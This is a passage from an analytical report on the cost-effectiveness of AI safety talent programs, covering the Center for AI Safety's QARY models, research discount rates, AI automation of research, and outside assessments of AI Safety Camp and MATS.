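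When another reader asked how the Center had estimated these conversions, the modelers replied that the ranking of the events hardly depends on them. The assumed effects on relevance differ between events by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by about seven. The reader objected that the ranking would change if workshops in fact converted a hundred times as many people as socials, or the reverse. The reader's argument is stronger. The assumed effects are similar because practitioners guessed similar numbers, which is weak evidence that the real effects are similar.

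The social was very probably worth holding, even if the 29,000 figure is too high by a factor of fifty. For its $5,200, it needs to produce only about 0.9 QARYs to match the funded scientist. One complete and lasting conversion of an average attendee is worth about 95 QARYs (2.2 × 10 × 4.3), so a 1% chance of converting one person who would not have switched otherwise is enough. The Trojan Detection Challenge has much less margin for error. It beats the funded scientist by a factor of only 2.3 and would lose its lead if the real shift in research were less than half the assumed one.

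### Why the best ratio need not scale

Nobody could spend $1 million at the social's estimated rate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million. That would take about 190 socials of this size, and a bigger social would soon run out of interested people at the conference. In the Center's curves of benefit against budget, the social scales less well than the workshop, although the modelers fitted the curves "very informally" and advise skepticism about them. They conclude that a funder with a sizable budget would probably want to run several kinds of program at once. The curves leave out the option of repeating an event at other conferences.

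The social's ratio is also fragile at the low end, because fixed costs take up $2,700 of its $5,200 budget. In a robustness test with higher labor costs, the budget could run out before the event supported any participants. In practice, the organizers would presumably spend a little more and hold the social anyway. At double the cost and with the same participants, it would still produce over 14,000 QARYs per $1 million.

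Prizes stop scaling for a different reason. In the model, the number of contenders depends on each one's expected winnings, which equal the prize money divided by the number of contenders. A bigger prize attracts more people, but each new entrant lowers everyone's expected winnings and so discourages others from entering. The modelers solve for the number of contenders at which these two effects balance.

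The hypothetical cheaper workshop shows how much this matters. It is identical to the real one except that it offers $75,000 less in awards:

| | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Additional award money | $75,000 | 110 | 1,500 |
| Actual workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

Cutting the budget by two-thirds loses less than a third of the benefit, so the cheaper workshop is more than twice as cost-effective. In the model, the additional $75,000 in award money still produced about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, nearly nine times as many as funding a scientist. But a second cheap workshop at another conference might have been a better use of the money.

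The other hypothetical program is a "power aversion prize", which resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge but concerns AI systems that avoid seeking power. The Center gives this topic a relevance of 100. The prize offers $15,000 less in awards than the challenge, and again 2% of contenders switch to the topic afterwards. It produces 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the challenge, or 9,900 per $1 million compared with 390.

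The modelers attribute a tenfold gain to the higher relevance, but the benefit rises nearly 19-fold. The rest of the increase probably arises because half of the challenge's contenders were already working on trojans, while hardly anyone would have been working on power aversion. It is sensible for prize designers to choose important topics that contenders aren't already studying, but this result adds little evidence for doing so. The figure of 100 is the Center's opinion, and the modelers carried over the 2% figure from the challenge without knowing whether people would switch as readily to a less established topic.

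### The research discount rate

Both models use the 20% research discount rate, which the modelers justify by how new subfields grow. Machine learning subfields often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers work on neglected problems and can influence everyone who follows. The modelers think mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. They consider even a 30% rate plausible, and say that if very advanced AI arrives earlier, that would be another reason for a high rate.

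The growth argument is reasonable for any one topic, but a career is not tied to one topic. Someone who finishes a PhD in 2031 could be the third person in a subfield that doesn't exist yet, with all the advantages of being early. The argument therefore better supports a high discount on future interpretability research than on future research in general.

Some people instead think the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models and better concepts. The modelers accept that such advances will make some research more relevant, including work on deception and power-seeking. But they argue that the language models of 2023 already showed forms of both, so researchers could already study them, and that benchmarks and evaluations stay useful even if the design of AI systems changes.

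The difference between the two views grows quickly with time. At the default rate, one research year today is worth as much as six done eight years from now, when today's undergraduates would be finishing their PhDs. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, one research year today is worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. The value of the same future PhD graduate therefore differs by a factor of about 26 between the two views.

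The discount rate matters most for comparing students with professionals. Changing it never changes the order of the three professional events, since all of them affect research that starts immediately. At 20%, all three also beat every student program, but the Trojan Detection Challenge beats the undergraduate stipends by only 390 to 340. Before the final adjustments, of which discounting is the largest, the stipends were ahead by 18,000 to 5,500. By rough interpolation between these figures, a discount rate of about 18% would put the stipends ahead.

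The Center found that the stipends become the best program of all at very low rates. This probably requires a negative rate, meaning a preference for later research, because the social would still beat the stipends by about 20 to 1 if research kept its full value forever. The social's total before the final adjustments was 394,000 QARYs per $1 million. Among the student programs, the student group is the most sensitive to the rate, ranking first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

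### Why relevance can change a result a thousandfold

Unlike the discount rate, the relevance weights have no limited plausible range, and no argument from data could narrow them. The models multiply the chance that someone changes topic by the weight of the new topic, so a 100% chance of moving from a relevance of 0 to 10 counts the same as a 1% chance of moving from 0 to 1,000. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* makes the same point with a 10% chance of moving to a topic with a relevance of 100.

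Both numbers are very uncertain. Nobody has measured how often a social leads someone to change topic, and 0.1% and 5% would both be defensible guesses. One expert might give the new topic a weight of 10 and another might give it 200. Someone who chose the higher figure for both numbers would get a result 1,000 times as high as someone who chose the lower figure for both. The modelers say that two plausible views could differ by three orders of magnitude for the student programs, and by more for the professional ones.

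Some of this uncertainty cancels out when programs are compared. If two programs steer people towards the same topic, doubling that topic's weight roughly doubles both results and doesn't change their ranking. The uncertainty doesn't cancel when the programs promote different topics, or when one of them moves people who were already doing useful work. A funder who regards trojans as no more important than adversarial robustness should give the challenge very little credit, because in that funder's view it moved people from one moderately useful topic to another.

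Better data, such as publication records, could show whether workshop attendees changed research topics more often than similar people who didn't attend, but not whether the new topic was ten times as important as the old one.

### If AI takes over much of the research

The models count research for 60 years, which assumes that human researchers will remain useful throughout. That looks much less likely in late 2026 than it did in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028. An undergraduate who received a stipend in 2023, with two years of college left, would finish a PhD around 2031, after that target date.

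OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's work. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

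Agents have also done well at safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, tested the model on public benchmarks and tried again. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, produced methods that did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. Benchmarks can measure whether a fix works for these problems, so the result is weaker evidence about areas where nobody knows how to measure success. But newly trained researchers often start on well-defined problems like these.

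Suppose human research stops mattering after five years, because AI does it better or because the important decisions have been made. The figures below are this report's own calculation, using the Center's 20% discount rate. They give the value of one person's career in years of research done today, ignoring changes in productivity and the chance that the person leaves AI. A career that runs from year a to year b is worth the integral of 0.8ᵗ from a to b, or (0.8ᵃ − 0.8ᵇ) ÷ 0.223.

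| Research starts | Human research matters for 60 years | Human research matters for 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| After 3 years of training | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| After 8 years of training | 0.75 | 0 |

The cutoff removes 55 of the 60 years, but someone who starts now loses only a third of their value because the discount had already made the distant years nearly worthless. Someone who needs three years of training loses almost two-thirds. With the cutoff, starting immediately is worth 3.6 times as much as starting in three years, up from about twice as much without it.

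By a rough estimate, applying the cutoff to the Center's programs would lower the figure for the social from 29,000 to about 20,000 QARYs per $1 million and the figure for the Trojan Detection Challenge from 390 to about 260. The scientist funded for one year would stay at 170. The stipends would fall by a much larger share, to somewhere between 70 and 170, which is no better than paying the scientist. A student who graduates in two years and goes straight into a research job would contribute about half as much as without the cutoff, and one who does a PhD perhaps a fifth as much, all of it during the PhD. Atlas's high school students would contribute almost nothing before the cutoff.

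There are two reasons not to apply these numbers mechanically. First, the modelers already saw short timelines as a reason for a high discount rate, so combining a 20% rate with a cutoff may count some of the same risk twice. With no discount, the five-year cutoff leaves five years of research for someone who starts now and two for someone who starts in three years, a ratio of 2.5. Second, the cutoff may not come. If the two columns are equally likely, a three-year training delay leaves about 1.6 discounted years and an eight-year delay about 0.4, so long training loses much, but not all, of its value.

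A bigger uncertainty is whether agents will replace researchers or make each of them more productive. If a researcher's useful output doubles every year for five years as the agents improve, and only then falls to zero, the later years count for more than the early ones, despite the discount. Someone who spends three years training would then still produce about two-thirds of the value of someone who starts today, compared with about a quarter when output is constant. The old argument for waiting until better tools exist would then apply to the agents that researchers use.

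Even in that case, the skills worth teaching would probably change. Anthropic (2026) argues that better models make it more important for researchers to set a good agenda and judge which projects deserve the effort. It was recruiting professors, technical founders and senior engineers for a residency, so it had a reason to flatter them, but it is also offering them the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Placements last six weeks to six months. If human research mattered for only five more years, a resident who needed the full six months to become useful would have about 2.5 discounted years left to contribute, compared with 3.0 for someone already in the field.

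The five-year cutoff also favors acceleration over recruitment. Getting someone to start in two years instead of three adds about 0.6 discounted years with or without the cutoff, because the extra year falls before year five. Recruiting someone new who starts in three years adds 2.3 discounted years without the cutoff but only 0.8 with it.

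## AI Safety Camp: an outside estimate of cost per new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that each spend a few months on a research project. It began in 2018 with in-person camps and now runs online and part-time. By the end of 2023 it had taken 251 people through eight editions and had no money left for salaries. Its organizers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to estimate what the camp had achieved. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimated that the camp cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each person who became an AI safety researcher because of it. They did not convert this into a cost per QARY.

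A day after the estimate appeared, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) quoted it in their appeal to donors, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and warned that they would not run another edition unpaid.

The consultancy also had ties to the camp through its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, who are alumni with friends in the community. The organizers could comment before publication. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the analysis. Holton and Yagudin disclosed the conflict in a note they added after publication. Leech also appears in the results as a typical example of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Remmelt agreed that readers should take all this into account and invited them to look for unsound premises.

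*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd, of MATS, replied that the camp did so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programs had little reason to.

### From 101 careers to a conversion rate

Holton and Yagudin surveyed alumni of every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of participants. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from camps 4, 5 and 6. Those camps were all online, and enough time had passed for later research to appear.

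| Evidence | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Plausibly changed course after the camp | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal, as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The count of 21 leaves out camp projects and work that grew out of them. Crediting the camp with all 21 assumes that none of them would have published without it, an assumption Holton and Yagudin call optimistic. They then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people.

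This filter only roughly approximates the counterfactual, because it tests what people had done before the camp, not what they would have done without it. A student with no research experience who had already decided to work on AI safety would count as a conversion, but a machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety would not. The count also misses anyone who took an engineering or policy job and never published.

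The first of these errors is probably the most serious, since people who apply to a safety camp tend to be interested in safety already, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an earlier assessment that the organizers did not commission, drew on interviews with participants and also noted that they were already becoming more involved in the field.

In the survey, another eight respondents said the camp had nudged them towards safety research, but that they were heading there anyway. Seventeen of the 24 were working in AI safety or had side projects in it. A placement rate from this survey would therefore be 71%, over four times the share who thought the camp had been decisive. (Holton and Yagudin give the number who called it pivotal as four in one place and five in another.)

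The 1.6% figure is based on the assumption that the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply. The figure is probably too low, because the career search found eight plausible conversions in three camps alone.

Holton judged 7.9% the most reasonable of the four rates. He was 70% confident that a camp run in the same way would have a rate between 5% and 10%, a range he did not calculate with a formula. He wrote that the result surprised him because he had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed.

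The rate is uncertain because it rests on only eight people. The 95% confidence interval for 8 of 101 runs from about 4% to 15%. At Holton's stated confidence of 70%, the interval runs from about 5.6% to 11.2%. His range is slightly narrower than this, so it doesn't allow for misjudged cases or changes in the camp. If half of the eight would have entered the field anyway, the true rate for these camps was 4%, which is outside his range.

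### Four costs for two different camps

To turn the rate into a cost, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000:

| | 10% converted | 5% converted |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 budget | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 budget | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Their summary leaves out the extremes and gives only the middle two figures, $12,000 and $30,000. But the two budgets are separate plans rather than the ends of an uncertain estimate, and a donor would know which one was on offer. *Funding case*, the organizers' December 2023 appeal, sets out both. The cheaper plan cost $58,000, nearly all of it four months' pay for two organizers, who would start the teams but not support them continuously. The full plan cost $313,000, including a third organizer, longer contracts and $185,000 in stipends for participants.

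Under Arb's assumptions, the cheap plan costs $6,000 to $12,000 per new researcher and the full plan $30,000 to $60,000. The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 runs from the cheap plan's highest estimate to the full plan's lowest. Using the 95% interval instead of 5–10% widens the ranges to $4,000 to $15,000 for the cheap plan and $20,000 to $75,000 for the full plan.

Holton and Yagudin also assumed 100 participants and the same conversion rate for both plans. Taken literally, this means that the extra $240,000 produces no additional researchers. The organizers expected the full plan to have 120 team members, which would lower its cost to between $26,000 and $52,000 per researcher. But if the cheaper plan could still take 100, the extra money would add only one or two researchers, at well over $100,000 each.

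The full plan makes sense on this measure only if stipends and closer support raise the conversion rate substantially, and Arb had no data on that. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, by a former participant who had taken a stipend of about $900, argues that the camp should spend stipend money on its organizers instead, noting that SPAR, the remote mentorship program, succeeds without stipends.

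### Past camps and future budgets

The conversions come from camps 4 to 6, but the budgets are for camps that had not yet happened. Public records don't clearly show what camps 4 to 6 spent. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 grant report lists $85,000 for the camp. If each of the three camps cost that much, the eight conversions cost about $32,000 each.

Another rough check uses grant totals. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* entry lists $600,000 in grants by July 2022, but after FTX collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000 in case of legal claims. Dividing the remaining $345,000 among all 251 participants gives about $1,400 each, or $17,000 per new researcher at a rate of 7.9%. Neither check counts unpaid work, and grants received are not the same as money spent, but the results suggest that the published range is the right order of magnitude for the early camps.

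The estimate may not apply to later camps. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one program. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the tracking data, which came from three fairly similar online camps. His reply is a good defense of the 7.9% as a description of camps 4 to 6, but the number is less informative about camps with a different format, and the format later changed. In the ninth edition, 130 participants joined 26 projects under research leads, who had proposed the projects and often had little experience. Leech agreed that the estimate probably doesn't generalize.

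Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps. But he thought the research leads for the 2023 camp were markedly weaker, and he recommended against funding it. He was therefore unwilling to judge the new camp by the record of the old ones, as he thought Arb was doing.

But Habryka was judging the research, and a mediocre project can still bring a good person into the field. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the safety organization Apollo Research, looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and thought they were no worse than those from his own year. He believes he might never have entered the field without the camp, and he donated €5,000 to it.

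### Counting heads when a few people matter most

Holton and Yagudin justify counting new researchers with a model adapted from the economics of growth:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

They argue that working hours, individual productivity and allocation (how well the field matches researchers to projects) all have limits, while the number of researchers can keep growing. They also doubt that a short camp has a lasting effect on anything but that number.

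The argument about limits concerns the very long run, but over a few years in a small field, one outstanding researcher can matter more than ten ordinary ones. Thomas Kwa, a critic of the camp, objected on the forum that research impact is heavily concentrated in a few people, so evaluators should add up the value of alumni's research rather than count the alumni. He also noted that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, and that neither had appeared at a top conference.

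Linsefors replied that the list covered only work done at the camp, while most of the benefit comes from what alumni do later. She accepted that exceptional people matter a great deal but was less sure how many of them would have succeeded without the camp, and eight cases are too few to tell. Holton and Yagudin considered Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, the most impactful of the eight. If one person does half of the group's useful research, much of the camp's value depends on whether that person needed the camp.

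### The comparison with research grants

Arb had no comparable figure for another training program, so Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals. Its "upskilling" grants, which pay people to learn the field, averaged $53,000 at an annual rate. They concluded that the camp would be as cheap or cheaper even if every such grant created a researcher who would not otherwise have existed. This holds for three of their four estimates, but not for the $60,000 one.

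Assuming that every grant succeeds favors the grants, but the comparison also favors the camp, because a year's grant pays for a year of full-time learning, while the camp pays for a few months of part-time work. Most participants then need further training that someone else pays for. Follow-on projects from the camp had raised about $600,000 in outside grants. Holton and Yagudin rightly list this as an achievement, but some of that money also helped turn participants into researchers, and the cost per researcher doesn't include it.

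They also asked whether a donor should spend $80,000 on a year of an existing researcher's time or about $40,000 on creating a new researcher. They don't explain the $40,000, which is above their published range, but it matches the cost per new researcher calculated from the full budget and a 7.5% conversion rate. They tentatively preferred the new researcher, who might work for many years with a company or government paying.

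Kidd called this a false equivalence, because a donor may not be able to have one without the other. He thought a shortage of training and mentorship limited the supply of new researchers more than a shortage of money did. He expected MATS's whole budget to achieve much less if it went to the Long-Term Future Fund to support independent researchers. Holton agreed that training programs at different stages complement each other. A low cost at one stage therefore doesn't show that additional money should go there, since that depends on whether people or funding are in shorter supply.

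Another commenter corrected how Holton and Yagudin valued a new researcher's work. If a funder with a fixed budget supports the newcomer, the project that loses funding is the weakest one that would have received a grant, not the next best. The gain is the difference in value between the newcomer's project and the one it displaces, so it could be large for an excellent newcomer and close to zero for an average one.

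Kidd also noted that several MATS alumni credited the camp with helping them learn to lead research, a benefit Arb had not counted. Holton thought this was worth following up. MATS was harder to compare, partly because Kidd sees its main purpose as accelerating people who might enter the field anyway.

Cost per participant is easily confused with cost per new researcher. In a separate exchange, Marius Hobbhahn, a former participant, guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. A reader multiplied Arb's range by 50, which implied that MATS spent $600,000 to $1.5 million per new researcher, and asked whether that could be right. Linsefors answered that Hobbhahn presumably meant the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 for the camp and, at her guess, about $50,000 for MATS. Multiplying Arb's range by that ratio is valid only if both programs turn the same share of participants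 into new researchers.

The Long-Term Future Fund is shutting down. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers have since set up large programs, including some for career changes. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. But the $53,000 figure is not badly out of date, because the current MATS stipend comes to $60,000 a year.

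### From new researchers to QARYs

When a commenter pointed Holton to the Center for AI Safety's models, he tried converting his result into their unit. He assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Joel Becker, another commenter, thought this much too high, because it ignored the Center's 20% discount rate and its low weight for engineers. Holton then revised the figure:

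| Assumption added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten research years for $30,000 | 333 |
| Discounting reduces ten years to 4.5 | 150 |
| Half become scientists, and engineers count for nothing | 75 |
| Research starts after a three-year delay | about 38 |

Holton said the last step would halve the result but didn't give the number. He also seems to have mixed up two programs in his first comparison. He thought 333 was similar to the Center's estimate for MLSS, its summer course, but that estimate was 19. The similar estimate was the one for undergraduate stipends, at 340.

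Even the figure of 38 isn't comparable with the Center's, because it leaves out research relevance. Holton's calculation in effect gives alumni's work a weight of 1, as if they all worked on adversarial robustness and would otherwise have done nothing relevant. An average weight of 10, the Center's figure for trojans, would raise the camp's figure to 380, higher than those of all four student programs, and an average of 0.1 would lower it to about 4.

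The camp's ninth edition ranged from agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) to copyright litigation, so there is no obvious average for the camp. Becker expected the Center's other adjustments to lower Holton's figure, and most of them probably would. But the adjustment for relevance and ability raised the Center's results for all four student programs.

The calculation also leaves out the lower output of researchers early in their careers, the chance that they leave AI, and the small but heavily weighted chance that one becomes a professor. Holton used only one of his four costs, which range from $6,000 to $60,000. The result would be 190 instead of 38 at the lowest cost, and 19 at the highest. If human research mattered for only five more years, the result would fall from 38 to about 14.

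The camp's relevance weight is unsettled, so the camp could rank above or below both the Center's student group (140) and the scientist the Center funds directly (170).

### No second estimate

Linsefors expected a second report from Arb. She had asked for interviews with the camp's most successful alumni about how much it had contributed to their success, and said the report would also cover people who had attended several programs. The report doesn't appear to have been published, and the camp's later appeals to donors contain no new estimate of the cost per researcher.

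Those appeals report outcomes without estimating what would have happened without the camp. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* for the eleventh edition lists 43 jobs in AI safety, ten organizations founded by alumni, and $1.4 million in grants to projects that started at the camp. The camp asked for $70,000 to host 35 projects, or $300,000 to host 40 and pay stipends. For the twelfth edition, it asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs. With 100 participants and the old conversion rate of 5–10%, the cost per new researcher would be about $13,000 to $25,000.

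The old rate is probably too high for a camp in 2026. According to the appeal for the eleventh edition, many other programs now train newcomers. Someone who discovers AI safety today has more ways into the field than the participants Arb tracked had, so they are less likely to need the camp.

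## MATS: what its alumni reports measure

MATS takes people who are already close to doing research and spends tens of thousands of dollars on each of them, whereas AI Safety Camp is cheap and takes beginners. MATS has published more about its alumni than most programs, but it has not published a cost per additional researcher.

Fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project with an experienced mentor. MATS pays for their housing, meals and computing and gives them a stipend. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and over 80% get it, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Since late 2021, 631 researchers have taken part.

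### The alumni who did not answer

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of these respondents, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%, or about 56 people.

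MATS heard nothing from the other 85. If none of them worked in the field, the placement rate was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. For any survey with response rate r in which a share p of respondents report some outcome, the true share lies between these bounds:

lowest = r × p

highest = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two always equals the share of people who didn't reply, which here is 54 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 72 replies is about 10 points either way, but it assumes a random sample, and these 72 people chose to reply.

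| Share of non-respondents in the field | Placement rate for all 157 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 39% (half the respondents' rate) | 57% |
| 78% (the same as respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Neither extreme is believable. The true rate was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, though busy researchers also fail to respond.

The bounds also depend on what counts as being in the field. Independent research can mean a funded project or a gap between jobs, and Kidd has said it is a worse option than a fellowship for many strong applicants. Counting only the roughly 35 respondents with a job or internship gives a range of 22% to 76%.

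The sample is also small enough that a few responses can noticeably change the results. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two more alumni working on capabilities responded too late for the analysis. Including them would raise the share to 3 out of 74, or 4%.

MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where alumni worked, as the camp's evaluators did, since most alumni's employers are public. Kidd has since said that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. That figure may come from this search, but his appeal to donors doesn't explain how alumni were counted. If 80% also held for the first four programs, then about 82% of the people who didn't answer the survey were in the field, a slightly higher share than among those who did. That could happen if alumni kept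 finding jobs after the survey closed, but it would still be unusual, and a short note on method would settle whether the pattern is real.

### Publications that "possibly" would not have happened

In the same survey, 68% of respondents (about 49 people) had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers share their work. MATS also reports that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program.

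The figure matches the 78% in alignment work only by coincidence. It is presumably a share of the 49 respondents who had published, because 78% of all 72 respondents would be 56 people, more than had published. That makes it about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents.

Pooling the two answers hides most of the information in them. Suppose "probably" means a 75% chance that the publication depended on MATS and "possibly" means 25%. MATS would then have caused about 29 of the 49 publishing records if all 38 people answered "probably", but only about 10 if they all answered "possibly". The published figure would be the same either way. "Possibly" may also mean much less than 25%, since people can tick it for anything they can't rule out. Reporting the two answers separately or asking alumni for a percentage would have avoided the problem.

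Even an unambiguous answer would be weak evidence about p₀, the entry rate without the program. Nearly every paper written during a fellowship depends on it, in the sense that the author would otherwise have been working on something else. An alumnus can truthfully say both that the paper would not exist without MATS and that they would have become a safety researcher anyway.

Respondents could also tick several effects at once, so adding the groups together counts some people twice. 10% said that MATS sped up their publication by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months, which together with the 78% comes to 102%. One alumnus, who had organized two conferences, reported that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months.

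The answers about jobs have a similar weakness, because a program can help almost everyone with their applications and still change very few people's choice of field. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview, and only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. A few alumni reported harm, including one who said that MATS had made them feel out of place among safety researchers and had slowed their involvement.

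### Newer outcomes and costs

MATS has published newer headline figures but no new analysis. In its recruitment post for the ninth program, it repeated the 80% figure and, like Kidd, limited it to people who graduated before 2025. By January 2026, MATS was applying "approximately 80%" to all alumni. Its September 2026 home page gives 75%, also for all alumni. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the program has got worse, because a larger share of the alumni had only just finished and some were still studying or looking for work.

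Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, which does not appear to have come out by early December. He has also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but those reviews are private.

Another alumni survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. An unsigned analysis of fellow selection at MATS (2026) draws on it, and the analyst warns that people who answer such surveys tend to be engaged and successful, so the results are best read as an upper bound. Kidd counted 446 alumni at the time, so the response rate was about 28%, and the lowest and highest possible placement rates are about 72 points apart. The employment results are also unusable because the analyst's table and text are inconsistent. The table of outcomes by cohort implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organizations and about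 81% at frontier labs, while the text puts the first figure at 50% to 80% or more.

The reasons alumni gave for MATS's effect on them are more informative. Thirty-two respondents to the MATS survey named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills make a person more useful, whereas a résumé line or a reference mostly helps employers choose that person over someone else.

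The published cost figures either give the cost of an additional fellow or leave out staff costs. The early figures are on the MATS page on the funding platform Manifund, and the later ones are on the MATS donation page and in Kidd's appeal.

| Program | Cost per fellow | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort of 60, about 2023 | $35,000 | Whole program, without staff time |
| Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | Each additional fellow |
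| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | Each additional fellow |
| Cohort of 90 | $25,000 | Each additional fellow, without staff |
| 2026 programs | $40,800 | Each additional fellow |

The next figure will probably be higher, because MATS is offering $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 program, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. A technical fellow who used the full computing budget for 12 weeks would cost about $62,000 before housing, meals and travel.

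The average cost is harder to find. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures. With 100 fellows twice a year, that is about $104,000 each. The true average was probably lower, since donations for 2024 came to only $6.2 million and some of the money received in 2025 must have been for later programs. The total also includes staff, offices and extensions, which the cost of an additional fellow largely leaves out. If extensions paid the $1,250 weekly stipend advertised on the home page, 6 to 12 months would add $32,500 to $65,000 for each fellow who stayed on.

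The table below converts these costs into a cost per additional researcher. It is an illustration, not an estimate by MATS. It uses the 75% placement rate and three guesses at the share of placements that MATS caused, because no published evidence establishes that share.

| Share of placements caused by MATS | At $40,800 per fellow | At $104,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $110,000 | $280,000 |
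| 25% | $220,000 | $560,000 |
| 10% | $540,000 | $1.4 million |

The highest estimate is nearly 13 times the lowest. The guess about causation contributes a factor of 5, and the choice between marginal and average cost contributes a factor of about 2.6. All six estimates are above the $12,000 to $30,000 that Holton and Yagudin published for AI Safety Camp. Kidd would object to the comparison, because MATS's main aim is not to create researchers from scratch.

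### What it is worth to start sooner

Kidd gave his reasons in reply to the assessment of the camp. He argued that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out along the way, that much of the knowledge passes only through apprenticeship, and that few people can mentor. In his view, a fellowship that brings promising people together with mentors therefore saves them years of finding their own way into the field. Without MATS, he said, junior researchers would realistically get a small grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails, while organizations would struggle to grow even when they had money.

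In an exchange with Holton, Kidd also argued that the number of people the field can absorb depends mostly on how many research leads it has, meaning people who can choose worthwhile projects and run them. Kidd said that competent software engineers were arriving in large numbers and needed someone to direct them. Holton agreed that a funder has to divide money between bringing new people into the field and speeding up the progress of those already in it, and hoped to model the choice mathematically.

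One assumption in that model is that safety research stays useful for a fixed number of years. Someone who starts six months sooner therefore adds half a year of useful research, and a new recruit adds all the years that remain.

| Useful years left | Six months as a share of them | The same at a 20% discount rate | People accelerated per new researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% (a twentieth) | 12% | 20 |
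| 6.5 | 8% | 14% | 13 |
| 3 | 17% (a sixth) | 22% | 6 |

The last column ignores discounting and gives the number of people a program would have to speed up by six months to match recruiting one person who starts now. With ten useful years left, speeding up ten people does half as much good as recruiting one researcher. With three years left, it does well over 1.5 times as much.

The middle row corresponds to the forecast Kidd gave in January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. His central estimate for human-level AI was mid-2033, about six and a half years from now, and he gave a 20% chance of it by 2028. Research might stay useful after that date or stop mattering before it. But he said people should worry most about the earlier scenarios, and the case for acceleration is strongest in those.

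MATS would have to save each fellow an average of about six months to roughly break even with paying researchers directly. At $40,800 a fellow, a six-month gain costs $81,600 per year of research, and Holton and Yagudin used $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's time. This comparison leaves out staff costs and the value of recruits and new organizations. If the average gain were two months, each year of research gained would cost about $245,000, and recruits and new organizations would have to make up the difference.

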